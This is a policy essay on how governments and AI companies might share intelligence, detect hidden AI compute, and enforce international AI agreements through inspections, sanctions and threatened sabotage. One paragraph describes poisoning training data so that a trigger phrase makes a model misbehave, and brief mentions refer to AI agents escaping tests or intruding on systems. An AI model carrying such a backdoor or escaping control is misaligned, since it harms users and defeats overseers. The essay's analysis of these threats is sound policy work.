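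Originator control can also hide the fact that two warnings come from the same source. If Britain and Australia both warn Japan about a site but neither is allowed to name its source, Japan cannot tell whether it has two independent pieces of evidence or the same American report twice. It may then become far too confident in the warning.

As a partial remedy, the originator can write a second version of the report that leaves out the source and approve it in advance for wider circulation. Recipients get the conclusion quickly but cannot check the evidence.

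### The disclosure dilemma

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2019) explain in *The Disclosure Dilemma* why governments often withhold evidence of wrongdoing. A state may want to reveal that another is breaking the rules, but the proof would show how it found out. For example, a satellite photograph reveals the camera's resolution, and a quoted phone call lets the target work out which phone is monitored and stop using it.

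Carnegie and Carson argue that international organisations help in these cases by keeping information secret, although scholars have long argued that they help by making it public. A state can give its evidence to a properly equipped body, which analyses it and acts on it, perhaps by sending inspectors, without showing it to everybody else. The accused state then faces the inspectors' own findings, and the spy or satellite that supplied the original evidence is not revealed.

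Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

The finding about sharing is the stronger of the two, because it follows fairly directly from the change in the IAEA's practice. The fall in undeclared facilities could have other causes, such as the wider inspection rights the IAEA gained after the 1991 Gulf War. Researchers can also count only the secret facilities that somebody eventually found. But national intelligence played a decisive part in exposing Iraq's programme and Fordow, which fits the argument.

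Carnegie and Carson note that states gain subtle leverage over a body that depends on their secret intelligence, since they can choose which violations to disclose. In an AI programme, the United States would probably supply much of the intelligence, and American agencies might tell inspectors a great deal about Chinese data centres and very little about those of a friendly country.

Inspectors also run a risk, because the intelligence they receive can be wrong or planted. The American double agent who told Moscow about an imaginary weapons programme could just as easily have misled inspectors. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, James Acton (2014) accepts that sharing endangers both agencies and inspectors, but concludes that arms control cannot be verified effectively without it. That is surely right for AI, because intelligence may be the only sign of a small hidden site.

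Governments have another reason for discretion. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken the rules, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it. Governments that understand this risk are selective about which violations they publicise. A government that heard about a rival's secret training run might well start its own. But officials could also use this argument to hide their failures, so someone outside the agencies should review what they withhold.

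The dilemma arises even inside a single government. Carnegie and Carson point out in *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* that intelligence officials who do not trust a president may withhold details from the White House, which then has less to disclose.

### An illustrative model of members and leaks

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the benefit and risk change as a programme grows. Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular hidden project and a 2% chance of leaking a secret that all members share. With *n* members, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9^*n*, and the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

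| Members | Chance that somebody notices | Chance that somebody leaks | Detection added by one more member | Leak risk added by one more member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 5.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 30 | 96% | 45% | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |

Each new member raises both the chance of detecting the project and the chance of a leak, but the gain in detection soon shrinks. When the programme already has a 96% chance of detecting the project, a new member can help only in the remaining 4% of cases, yet it can still do nearly as much damage by leaking as an early member could.

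To find the best size, let *p* be each member's chance of noticing and *q* its chance of leaking. Let *B* be the benefit of noticing the project and *C* the cost of a leak, in the same units. A new member adds to detection only if the existing *n* members have all missed the project, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. It adds to the leak risk only if none of them has leaked. The new member is therefore worth adding when:

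*Bp*(1 − *p*)^*n* > *Cq*(1 − *q*)^*n*

If *p* is larger than *q*, this rearranges to:

*n* < ln(*Bp*/*Cq*) / ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

If a leak does as much harm as a detection does good, the right-hand side is ln 5 / ln(0.98/0.9), or about 18.9. A programme with 18 members should therefore admit a nineteenth but not a twentieth. If a leak does twice as much harm, the best size falls to 11, and if it does half as much, the best size rises to 28. Once the harm from a leak reaches about 4.6 times the benefit of a detection, a government that knows the secret should not tell any other government.

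The calculation treats a leak and a detection as separate events, but a leak might ruin the search by warning the hidden actor. In that case, the programme succeeds only if at least one member detects the actor and no member leaks. The chance of success rises from 37% with five members to 53% with ten, peaks at 59% with 17, and falls to 52% with 30.

Members also differ in how likely they are to notice and to leak. A candidate is worth admitting if it is sufficiently more likely to notice than to leak, and the required ratio rises as the group grows. If a leak does as much harm as a detection does good, the candidate must be more than 2.3 times as likely to notice as to leak for a group of ten, 5.5 times for a group of twenty and 12.9 times for a group of thirty.

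Suppose many smuggled servers pass through a country that has weak security but excellent customs records. If it had a 30% chance of noticing the project and a 5% chance of leaking, the ratio of the two would be 6, and a group of twenty should admit it despite the risk of a leak. An ally with strong security that sees only what the other members already see may be a worse choice.

### When members share the same blind spots

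Real members do not detect threats independently. If ten governments rely on three sources between them, such as one ally's satellites, one customs database and one company's reports, they have only three separate chances to notice, and the probability of detection falls from 65% to 27%. The leak risk stays at 18% because all ten still have their own officials and computers.

Whether anyone can find the project may also depend on how well its owner has hidden it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner has hidden it perfectly, and otherwise each member has a 20% chance of noticing it. Each member's average chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of ten members notices falls to 45%, and adding members can never raise it above 50%. If a leak does as much harm as a detection does good, the best size drops from 19 members to 8.

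Leaks can also have a common cause. If all members store their reports in one database, one intruder can steal them all. Separate systems avoid that but make it harder to match one country's log with another's.

The risk of a leak also grows with time. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking a secret each year, there is a 64% chance that at least one of five members will leak it within ten years. Attack indicators will be worthless by then, which is another reason to share them widely, but a human source may need protection for decades.

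Independence fails most when a member is running the hidden project. Sharing the suspicion with the whole group is then certain to warn that member, however trustworthy the others are.

### Tiers of access

A programme can share more information with some members than with others. For example, five governments could form an inner group that shares the most sensitive intelligence, while another 25 look for evidence and send in what they find. The outer members would receive alerts and specific requests, such as a list of server models to check at the border.

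This arrangement has drawbacks. The outer members search with less guidance, so suppose that each has a 5% chance of noticing the project instead of 10%. The requests also reveal some information, so suppose that each outer member has a 0.2% chance of a leak as damaging as one from the inner group.

| Arrangement | Chance that somebody notices | Chance that somebody leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 members that know everything | 41% | 10% |
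| 30 members that know everything | 96% | 45% |
| 5 inner and 25 outer members | 84% | 14% |

Even on these less favourable assumptions, two tiers provide most of the benefit of a large programme with little more risk of leaks than a small one. Computer emergency teams already work in a similar way. Under their Traffic Light Protocol, the sender marks a message with a colour to show how far recipients may share it.

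The weakness is political, because outer members may tire of supplying evidence to an inner group that tells them little. If 12 of the 25 stopped supplying it, the chance of detection would fall from 84% to 70%. The inner group therefore has to give them something in return, at least a warning when one of them is in danger.

### The cryptography secret of December 2026

A recent case tested this kind of arrangement on a secret about cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum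 cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said that the post-quantum standards did not have these weaknesses.

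In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Jim VandeHei (2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, and that the administration asked them to pause the work. He writes that the government and the companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. According to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

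Other governments learned very different amounts. Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. In keeping with originator control, he would not name the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

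European Union officials had to assess the risk and calm the public with little reliable information, according to a Politico report summarised by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo in *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europeans to get the most important facts late. The EU belongs to the same AI evaluation network as the United States, but it was not built for sharing such secrets.

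The case for withholding the method is strong. Companies and governments need years to replace cryptography, but an attacker could use a published method at once. A spy agency that has recorded encrypted traffic could also read it. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and each additional copy would make theft easier. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which suggests that secrecy still protects people from them.

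Most defenders could also act without knowing the secret, because the advice to adopt post-quantum cryptography is the same whatever the flaw is. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies gave that advice together. This spread the warning without making the method widely known, which is what a system of tiers should achieve.

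The main argument against withholding is that someone else may find the same weaknesses. Two companies had already found them independently. In another invented example, if five other laboratories each had an independent 20% chance of finding them within a year, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If others are likely to find a secret soon, protecting it is worth less and the case for telling more allies is stronger.

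Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to set priorities. A bank with thousands of systems needs to know which to replace first, and a warning about "some cryptographic systems" gives it little help. According to Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026), the vague announcement caused confusion, and experts had to explain that there was no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward to the first half of 2027, and an outsider cannot tell who has judged the danger correctly.

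Withholding the facts also gives the United States power over its partners. European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge whether their infrastructure is safe, according to Clark and Roussi's *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (2026). The fear is reasonable even if the NSA is honest, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it benefits from knowing about weaknesses that others do not.

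Restricting the research would be a much bigger step than restricting its results. Geller reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026) that technology companies and independent experts say such controls would harm national security. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison, welcomed the timing because public attacks on new schemes build confidence in those that survive before the world depends on them.

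Green's argument is convincing for schemes nobody uses yet, but it does not show that a company should publish an attack on one that protects bank accounts. The companies were right to keep the method secret for now. The US government could still have told cryptographers in more allied governments, in confidence, which algorithms to replace first. It could also have set a date for publishing the rest, because officials otherwise have little reason ever to decide that the world is ready for publication.

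### Bringing in the companies

The cryptography secret began in private laboratories, and companies also hold the account records that help identify attackers. Several American proposals would give these companies a regular way to communicate with the government.

Rebecca Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre where officials and companies would combine what they know. Hersman writes that when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models in June, the two sides had no shared facts and improvised the rules. The government knew about threats but kept that knowledge classified, while the company knew its model.

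Hersman expects the next such crisis to involve biology. Companies and agencies already have ways to exchange information about cyberattacks because these are common, but they have no established channel for biological attacks, which are rare. An AI company might see a customer ask a series of odd questions about a virus without knowing that an intelligence agency is already worried about the customer's group.

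In *AI Integrity*, Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne (2026) propose that the US Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which AI developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. They are mainly concerned with attackers who secretly alter a model, for instance by planting text in its training data so that a trigger phrase makes it misbehave.

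Such an attacker can stay hidden for a long time. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, did something similar to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Developers collect much of their training data from the same public websites, so a developer that found poisoned documents could warn the others before they trained on them.

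In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements. Sharing information and incidents came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for security companies that could profit from the recommendations. But the conflicts they list mostly concern testing, auditing and tools for monitoring agents, so the ranking for information sharing is less suspect. The panel was small, and its members judged what would be useful without measuring what had worked.

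These centres would connect American companies with the American government. A victim in Jakarta would benefit only if a centre could pass a warning abroad, and originator control might prevent that. A coordinated programme would need similar centres in each participating country, or an agreement that the American centres would answer foreign requests.

Companies can leak information too, so they count as members. In the illustrative model, five governments and ten companies make 15 parties, with a 79% chance of noticing a project and a 26% chance of a leak. A model provider may still be worth including, because nobody else can see its customers' prompts. It can search its records for a server address without knowing a spy's name.

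### What rivals can safely work on together

The United States and China will not share intelligence sources, but they might still jointly develop some of the tools that a programme needs. The Oxford-led study *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four dangers in joint safety research. Such research could make AI more capable everywhere or help a rival catch up. It could also expose secrets about other technologies, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give a rival a chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

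They then consider four areas of work, and find verification research and writing common protocols less risky than building shared infrastructure or evaluating models together. Shared computers can serve harmful projects as well as safety research. Joint tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon may require knowledge that neither side wants to reveal.

Verification research is easier because it is usually meant to confirm a claim one side has already made, such as how much compute a training run used. The parties can also agree beforehand on what an inspector may see. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

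An engineer who helps design a monitoring device could leave a hidden flaw that lets a government fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the device openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors in a data centre might also learn about its security systems while counting its chips.

The study relies on reasoning rather than a record of leaks from joint projects. By design, it leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so a subject it identifies as safe may still be of little use. Verification is both relatively safe and useful, because governments will need monitoring devices that both sides trust if they ever agree to limit AI development. But it helps mainly at declared facilities, and finding hidden ones would still depend on intelligence that rivals don't share.

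A government sometimes gains by giving technology to a rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about its weapons, and Americans were safer if Soviet warheads had them too. A government might likewise gain by sharing a method for stopping AI agents from escaping a test, provided the method did not also make the agents more capable.

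Common protocols are the easiest place to begin because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a shared definition of an AI incident and rules on what to report and to whom. The United States and China could start by agreeing, without revealing any secrets, what would trigger an alert on their planned incident channel.

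## What can a coalition do about members that cheat and states that stay out?

The hardest cheat to stop is a government that signs an agreement to limit AI development, opens its known data centres to inspectors and secretly builds another. Search methods that need the government's help won't find the secret one. A coalition can try to keep the hidden project too small to matter, or make the government afraid of getting caught. States that never sign have broken no promise, so the coalition has to persuade them, pressure them or proceed without them.

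### How much could a member hide?

The most detailed public estimate of how much computing power a cheating member could hide comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The group sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside this range.

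The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies well and that China runs its diversion well. It also counts a secret project as detected only once American officials have unambiguous evidence, though they might strongly suspect one long before then. The group's members had differing intuitions about this part of their work and say they are still very uncertain about it.

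A small share of the world's compute can still be a lot of chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median when it published was 1.5 million. In one branch, a Chinese project has about 500,000. Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that this project is underneath a hydroelectric power station.

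The low share depends on finding nearly all existing chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that investigators could trace 98.5% of them. Most are in enormous data centres, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. American and Chinese auditors would also watch the chip factories so that new chips went only to monitored sites.

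Today's smuggling gives a rough check on the AI Futures Project's estimate. By Epoch AI's median estimate, about 360,000 H100-equivalents of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had gone undetected. If the world total was some 20 million, of which China held about a tenth, that would be close to 2% of the total, a little above the 1.4% at the top of the project's interval. This suggests that 1.4% is not an extreme upper limit, but it does not refute the estimate, because the undetected chips are scattered among many buyers and American enforcement has been much weaker than the plan assumes.

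A state that could not hide enough AI chips would struggle to replace them with ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run used AI chips and still reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. *Plan A* estimates that it would take 5–10% of the world's phones and personal computers to train one frontier model. No government could use that many without being noticed.

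### What could a hidden project achieve?

The AI Futures Project argues that a hidden AI project would be too slow to win. A reply from the AI Futures Project's side in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal, and around a 10% chance of building AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage over other countries.

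These figures come from a model in which AI progress depends heavily on compute. If somebody found a method that needed far less compute, a small project could move much faster. Kokotajlo replies that if 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the giant declared data centres could do it in a few months, so the world without a deal would be even more dangerous.

That is a good argument for having a deal, but it is less reassuring once the deal exists, because the agreement holds back the declared data centres while a hidden one can go as fast as its chips allow. The declared projects' extra compute protects the other members only if they learn about the cheating in time and agree to use that compute.

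How much a hidden project gains therefore depends on how far everyone else has slowed down. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposed dismantling the whole AI chip industry. Someone defending the scenario replied that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage under *Plan A* but might bring a large one under a complete shutdown, because by 2040 the hidden researchers might have made their methods ten or a hundred times more efficient while nobody else had advanced.

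The participant answered that chips probably wear out after about five years, that spies would very likely find the site, and that turning a clever AI into military power would take factories and robots that other countries could see. Wear is a problem for the cheat if no factory makes replacements, but it matters less under *Plan A*, where production continues and some new chips might leak.

A hidden project could also do harm without winning a race. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it would have nearly as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. It could probably build models without safeguards that are at least as good as those of that time, and use them for hacking or weapons research. Keeping the hidden share below 1.4% would not prevent that.

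The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would have less than a 10% chance of winning, and concludes that a government would not find the attempt worthwhile. But under the simple model of deterrence used earlier for inspections, a 10% chance justifies the attempt if the gain from success is more than nine times the penalty for failure. A reader of the group's blog adds that China's aim might be to slow America down. In that case, China could sign an agreement, benefit from the American slowdown and keep a hidden project as insurance.

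The agreement is much more likely to fall apart than to lose to a hidden project, by the group's figures. The reply that gave the hidden project a 10% chance also gave the agreement about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly weakening by 2040. Alexander points to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left within three years. The American–Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the final one in 2023, and that treaty expired in 2026.

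If the coalition collapsed, the world could be worse off than before. *Plan A* restrains software but lets the number of chips grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as when the pause began. If each tenfold increase makes AI progress about five times faster, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a dangerous leap that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks. The enormous declared data centres would then matter more than a hidden project, because their owners could use them for the same purpose.

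### Four ways to organise a coalition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted the strictest agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, monitor AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Members could request challenge inspections and act against any state that kept pursuing superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. They would start with measures such as sanctions and use sabotage or force only as a last resort.

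The researcher Haydn Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on the nuclear regime. An international AI agency would inspect and certify each country's rules for frontier AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material. A separate treaty, based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would then allow only certified countries to import advanced chips. Countries that cheated or stayed out would be unable to import these chips, which would penalise them without anyone having to threaten war.

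*Plan A* relies on openness. Companies would publish how they train their models, and each side would monitor the other's data centres. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the other's newer data centres, a threat the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the fourth design, which needs no treaty. States would watch one another's AI projects and sabotage any that looked like a bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

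| Design | What members promise | What happens to a cheat | What happens to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Limits on training, chips and research | Inspection, then penalties that could end in force | The same penalties if it pursues superintelligence |
| Belfield's agency and treaty | Certified national rules for frontier AI | It loses access to advanced chips | It never gains access |
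| *Plan A* | Open research and monitored data centres | Its rival can destroy its newer data centres | Members offer it a share of the benefits |
| Threatened sabotage | Nothing | Rivals sabotage a bid for dominance | The same |

Belfield's design is the easiest to build gradually, because it extends existing export controls. It is weakest against a state that makes its own chips. Outsiders can also wait for better terms. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, yet in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the usual ban on nuclear trade. A country that expects to become too important to exclude may see little reason to accept inspections now.

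All the designs also need a way to decide whether a member has cheated. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of *Plan A*, objects that the plan has none. In one episode of the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and the two presidents settle the dispute by bargaining and threatening each other. The critique argues that governments sign agreements partly to avoid such confrontations. Kokotajlo's side replied that openness without a fixed procedure would still be better than today's situation, and invited better proposals.

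The critique is right that this would put governments off signing. The gap is especially serious for hidden projects, where the evidence is likely to be an informant's story and a few odd invoices. The accused would deny everything, and the accuser would want to protect its source. A procedure could at least settle in advance who hears the evidence, how quickly the host must admit inspectors, and which penalties follow if it refuses.

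### Does the threat of sabotage work against a hidden target?

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that sabotaging a rival's AI project is relatively easy, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They think this already restrains the major powers, because each knows the others could ruin its project. To keep this deterrent stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance what would trigger each level of response, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them.

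The threat of sabotage is fairly well suited to a bid for dominance that uses most of a country's chips, because such a project would be large and visible. But nobody can sabotage a hidden site they have not found. If spies had a 40% chance of finding a hidden project in time, and an attack had an 80% chance of stopping it, the project would survive 68% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They treat preparing cyberattacks as a well-defined technical job, but list watching rival projects and agreeing on thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no final solution.

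Attacking the wrong target may be an even bigger danger. Suppose an intelligence agency looks at 1,000 cases of possible cheating, of which 100 are real. If it flags 80% of the real cases and 5% of the others, it will find 80 real projects and raise 45 false alarms. More than a third of attacks based on its warnings would then hit an innocent country. If only 20 of the cases were real, it would find 16 real projects and raise 49 false alarms, and three-quarters of the attacks would be mistakes.

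Whether a government attacks on such evidence depends on which mistake it fears more. Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is guilty, *H* the harm that a successful attack would prevent, and *W* the harm of attacking an innocent country. If attacks always succeed, an attack makes sense when:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

If a wrongful attack and a secret superintelligence would be equally bad, the government should attack once the target is more likely guilty than not. If it thinks a wrongful attack is three times as bad, because it could start a war, it needs to be 75% sure and would ignore most warnings about hidden projects. If it thinks a secret superintelligence would be four times as bad as a wrongful attack, it needs to be only 20% sure, so it would attack even in the second example, where three out of four targets are innocent.

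Mistakes also weaken deterrence. A government gains by obeying the rules only if doing so makes an attack less likely. If a country that cheats has an 80% chance of being attacked and one that obeys has a 5% chance, obeying lowers the risk by 75 percentage points. If better concealment and worse intelligence changed those chances to 30% and 20%, obeying would lower the risk by only 10 points.

The victim of covert sabotage may also fail to recognise it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers widely attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010 while making the damage look like mechanical failure. Iran replaced the machines and carried on enriching uranium. An AI laboratory whose training run was sabotaged might likewise blame its own software and try again. A laboratory might also mistake an ordinary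 fault, or an intrusion by an escaped AI agent, for an attack by a rival and retaliate.

*Plan A* would let a government punish a rival's secret project without knowing where it is, by threatening data centres that everybody can see. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this. New chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Or the United States could build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without firing missiles at anyone's home territory. Either government would still have to be confident that the secret project existed.

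Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat, because the other side would respond in kind. Under the plan, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much if both lost their newer data centres and fell back on chips in storage. China would therefore weaken its own position by punishing an American violation. The threat puts more pressure on China than on the United States, which is awkward because the deal needs China's agreement.

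Nuclear deterrence also benefits from a clear signal, since radar can detect a missile launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a dangerous step in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree with one another. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide to attack when they detect a violation, so that a government could not hesitate. That would make the threat more credible, but any false alarm would also trigger an attack.

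Threatening sabotage is therefore a poor response to modest hidden projects. The threat may discourage a government from openly racing ahead, and it gives governments a reason to show rivals that their data centres are harmless. For a suspected site with a few thousand chips, a coalition needs penalties that it can impose on weaker evidence and reverse if the suspicion is wrong.

### Sanctions, denied chips and seized cargo

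Economic penalties are easier to reverse than an attack, and the United States already has several. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American technology. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* explains that the department can do this even if the company has broken no American law, so the list works as a kind of secondary sanction on businesses in other countries. A company in Dubai that helped to equip a secret data centre could lose its American suppliers without a trial.

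Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, argued in congressional testimony for stronger civil penalties, which require less evidence than a criminal conviction. That makes them useful against hidden actors, who leave little proof. But the authorities will also punish more innocent companies by mistake, so companies need a quick way to appeal.

Governments can also cut off supplies quickly. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the Commerce Department wrote to three American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment in April 2026, telling them to halt sales to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. But Reuters had reported a month earlier that Hua Hong could already make 7-nanometre chips, a major step for China's industry. The order could slow the company's expansion, but could not remove the machines Hua Hong already had.

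A penalty also fails if the offender keeps what it gained. In June the department issued guidance on an enforcement gap that had let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy restricted chips. FDD (2026) points out that the guidance lets firms that bought such chips without a licence keep using them until further notice. This may be for practical reasons, since sudden shutdowns would harm ordinary customers. But other buyers could reasonably conclude that they would benefit from buying chips first and dealing with the rules later.

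Withholding chips from a country gives it a reason to make its own. Beijing recently told Chinese data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. If China no longer needs foreign chips, a coalition cannot punish it by withholding them. The same penalty could work for many years against a smaller country with no chip industry.

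Interdiction, the seizure of goods on their way to a buyer, worked against the Khan network when a few friendly governments knew which ship to stop. Smuggled chips travel in much smaller shipments. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight advanced chips. A navy cannot search for boxes of that size, so the coalition depends on customs officers in the countries where the goods change hands.

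India has signed the San Francisco Declaration, while Vietnam and Malaysia have not. Signing evidently does not secure a country's ports, though most of these shipments may well have come before the declaration. A coalition could ask more of members than of outsiders, for instance by requiring a seller to confirm that one order of chips has arrived before it sends the next.

### What would make outsiders join?

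Rewards can influence countries that have done nothing to deserve a penalty. The Biden administration tried to use access to American chips as a reward in its AI diffusion framework of January 2025. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, countries in a middle tier could get large quantities of chips through approved cloud companies. To qualify, the companies had to report regularly on where their chips were and plan how to limit Chinese equipment in their data centres.

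The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect, so there is no evidence of whether the offer would have worked. But a government can withdraw such an offer as easily as it makes one, and a country that had passed new laws and removed Chinese equipment to qualify would have gained little from doing so.

*Plan A* offers outsiders more. According to Astral Codex Ten, countries that followed the rules would get data centres on their territory, access to the best AI and a share of the wealth it produced. Alexander does not think their participation is strictly necessary, because no country besides the United States and China could do much on its own with AI.

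Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control essential parts of the chip supply chain, and each would want something in return for cooperating, such as exemptions, technology or a promise of military protection. Friedman is right about these suppliers, since neither the United States nor China can monitor new chips without the factories and machines the suppliers control.

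States outside the coalition also matter because they could host people it has shut out. A country with cheap electricity and no AI industry could make money by renting them data centre space. The coalition would have to offer that country more than the business was worth, or threaten to cut off its supply of chips. Either would be fairly easy for a few dozen large data centres, but securing the cooperation of every country where somebody could hide a small one would be much harder.

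### Would Washington and Beijing accept any of this?

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, considers enforceable AI agreements currently untenable for Washington and Beijing. One reason, explained in Friedman's essay, is that both governments could fear an AI disaster and still disagree about who should lead in AI. Washington would not accept a deal that helped China catch up, and Beijing would see one that preserved the American lead as containment. Better verification cannot solve this, because each side would reject the terms even if it were certain that the other would keep them.

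Friedman also thinks *Plan A* would require America to direct private companies as quickly as China does, and China to become as open to auditors as America. He reports that the plan's authors individually put the chance of anything like it happening at between 3% and 15%.

Supporters of a deal expect the incentives to change as AI becomes more powerful. They argue that China is behind, has far less compute and would prefer an enforced tie to a defeat. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether Beijing agrees. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. Kokotajlo's side replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. A deal still requires at least one of the two countries to believe that it is losing, and both to believe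 that the race is dangerous.

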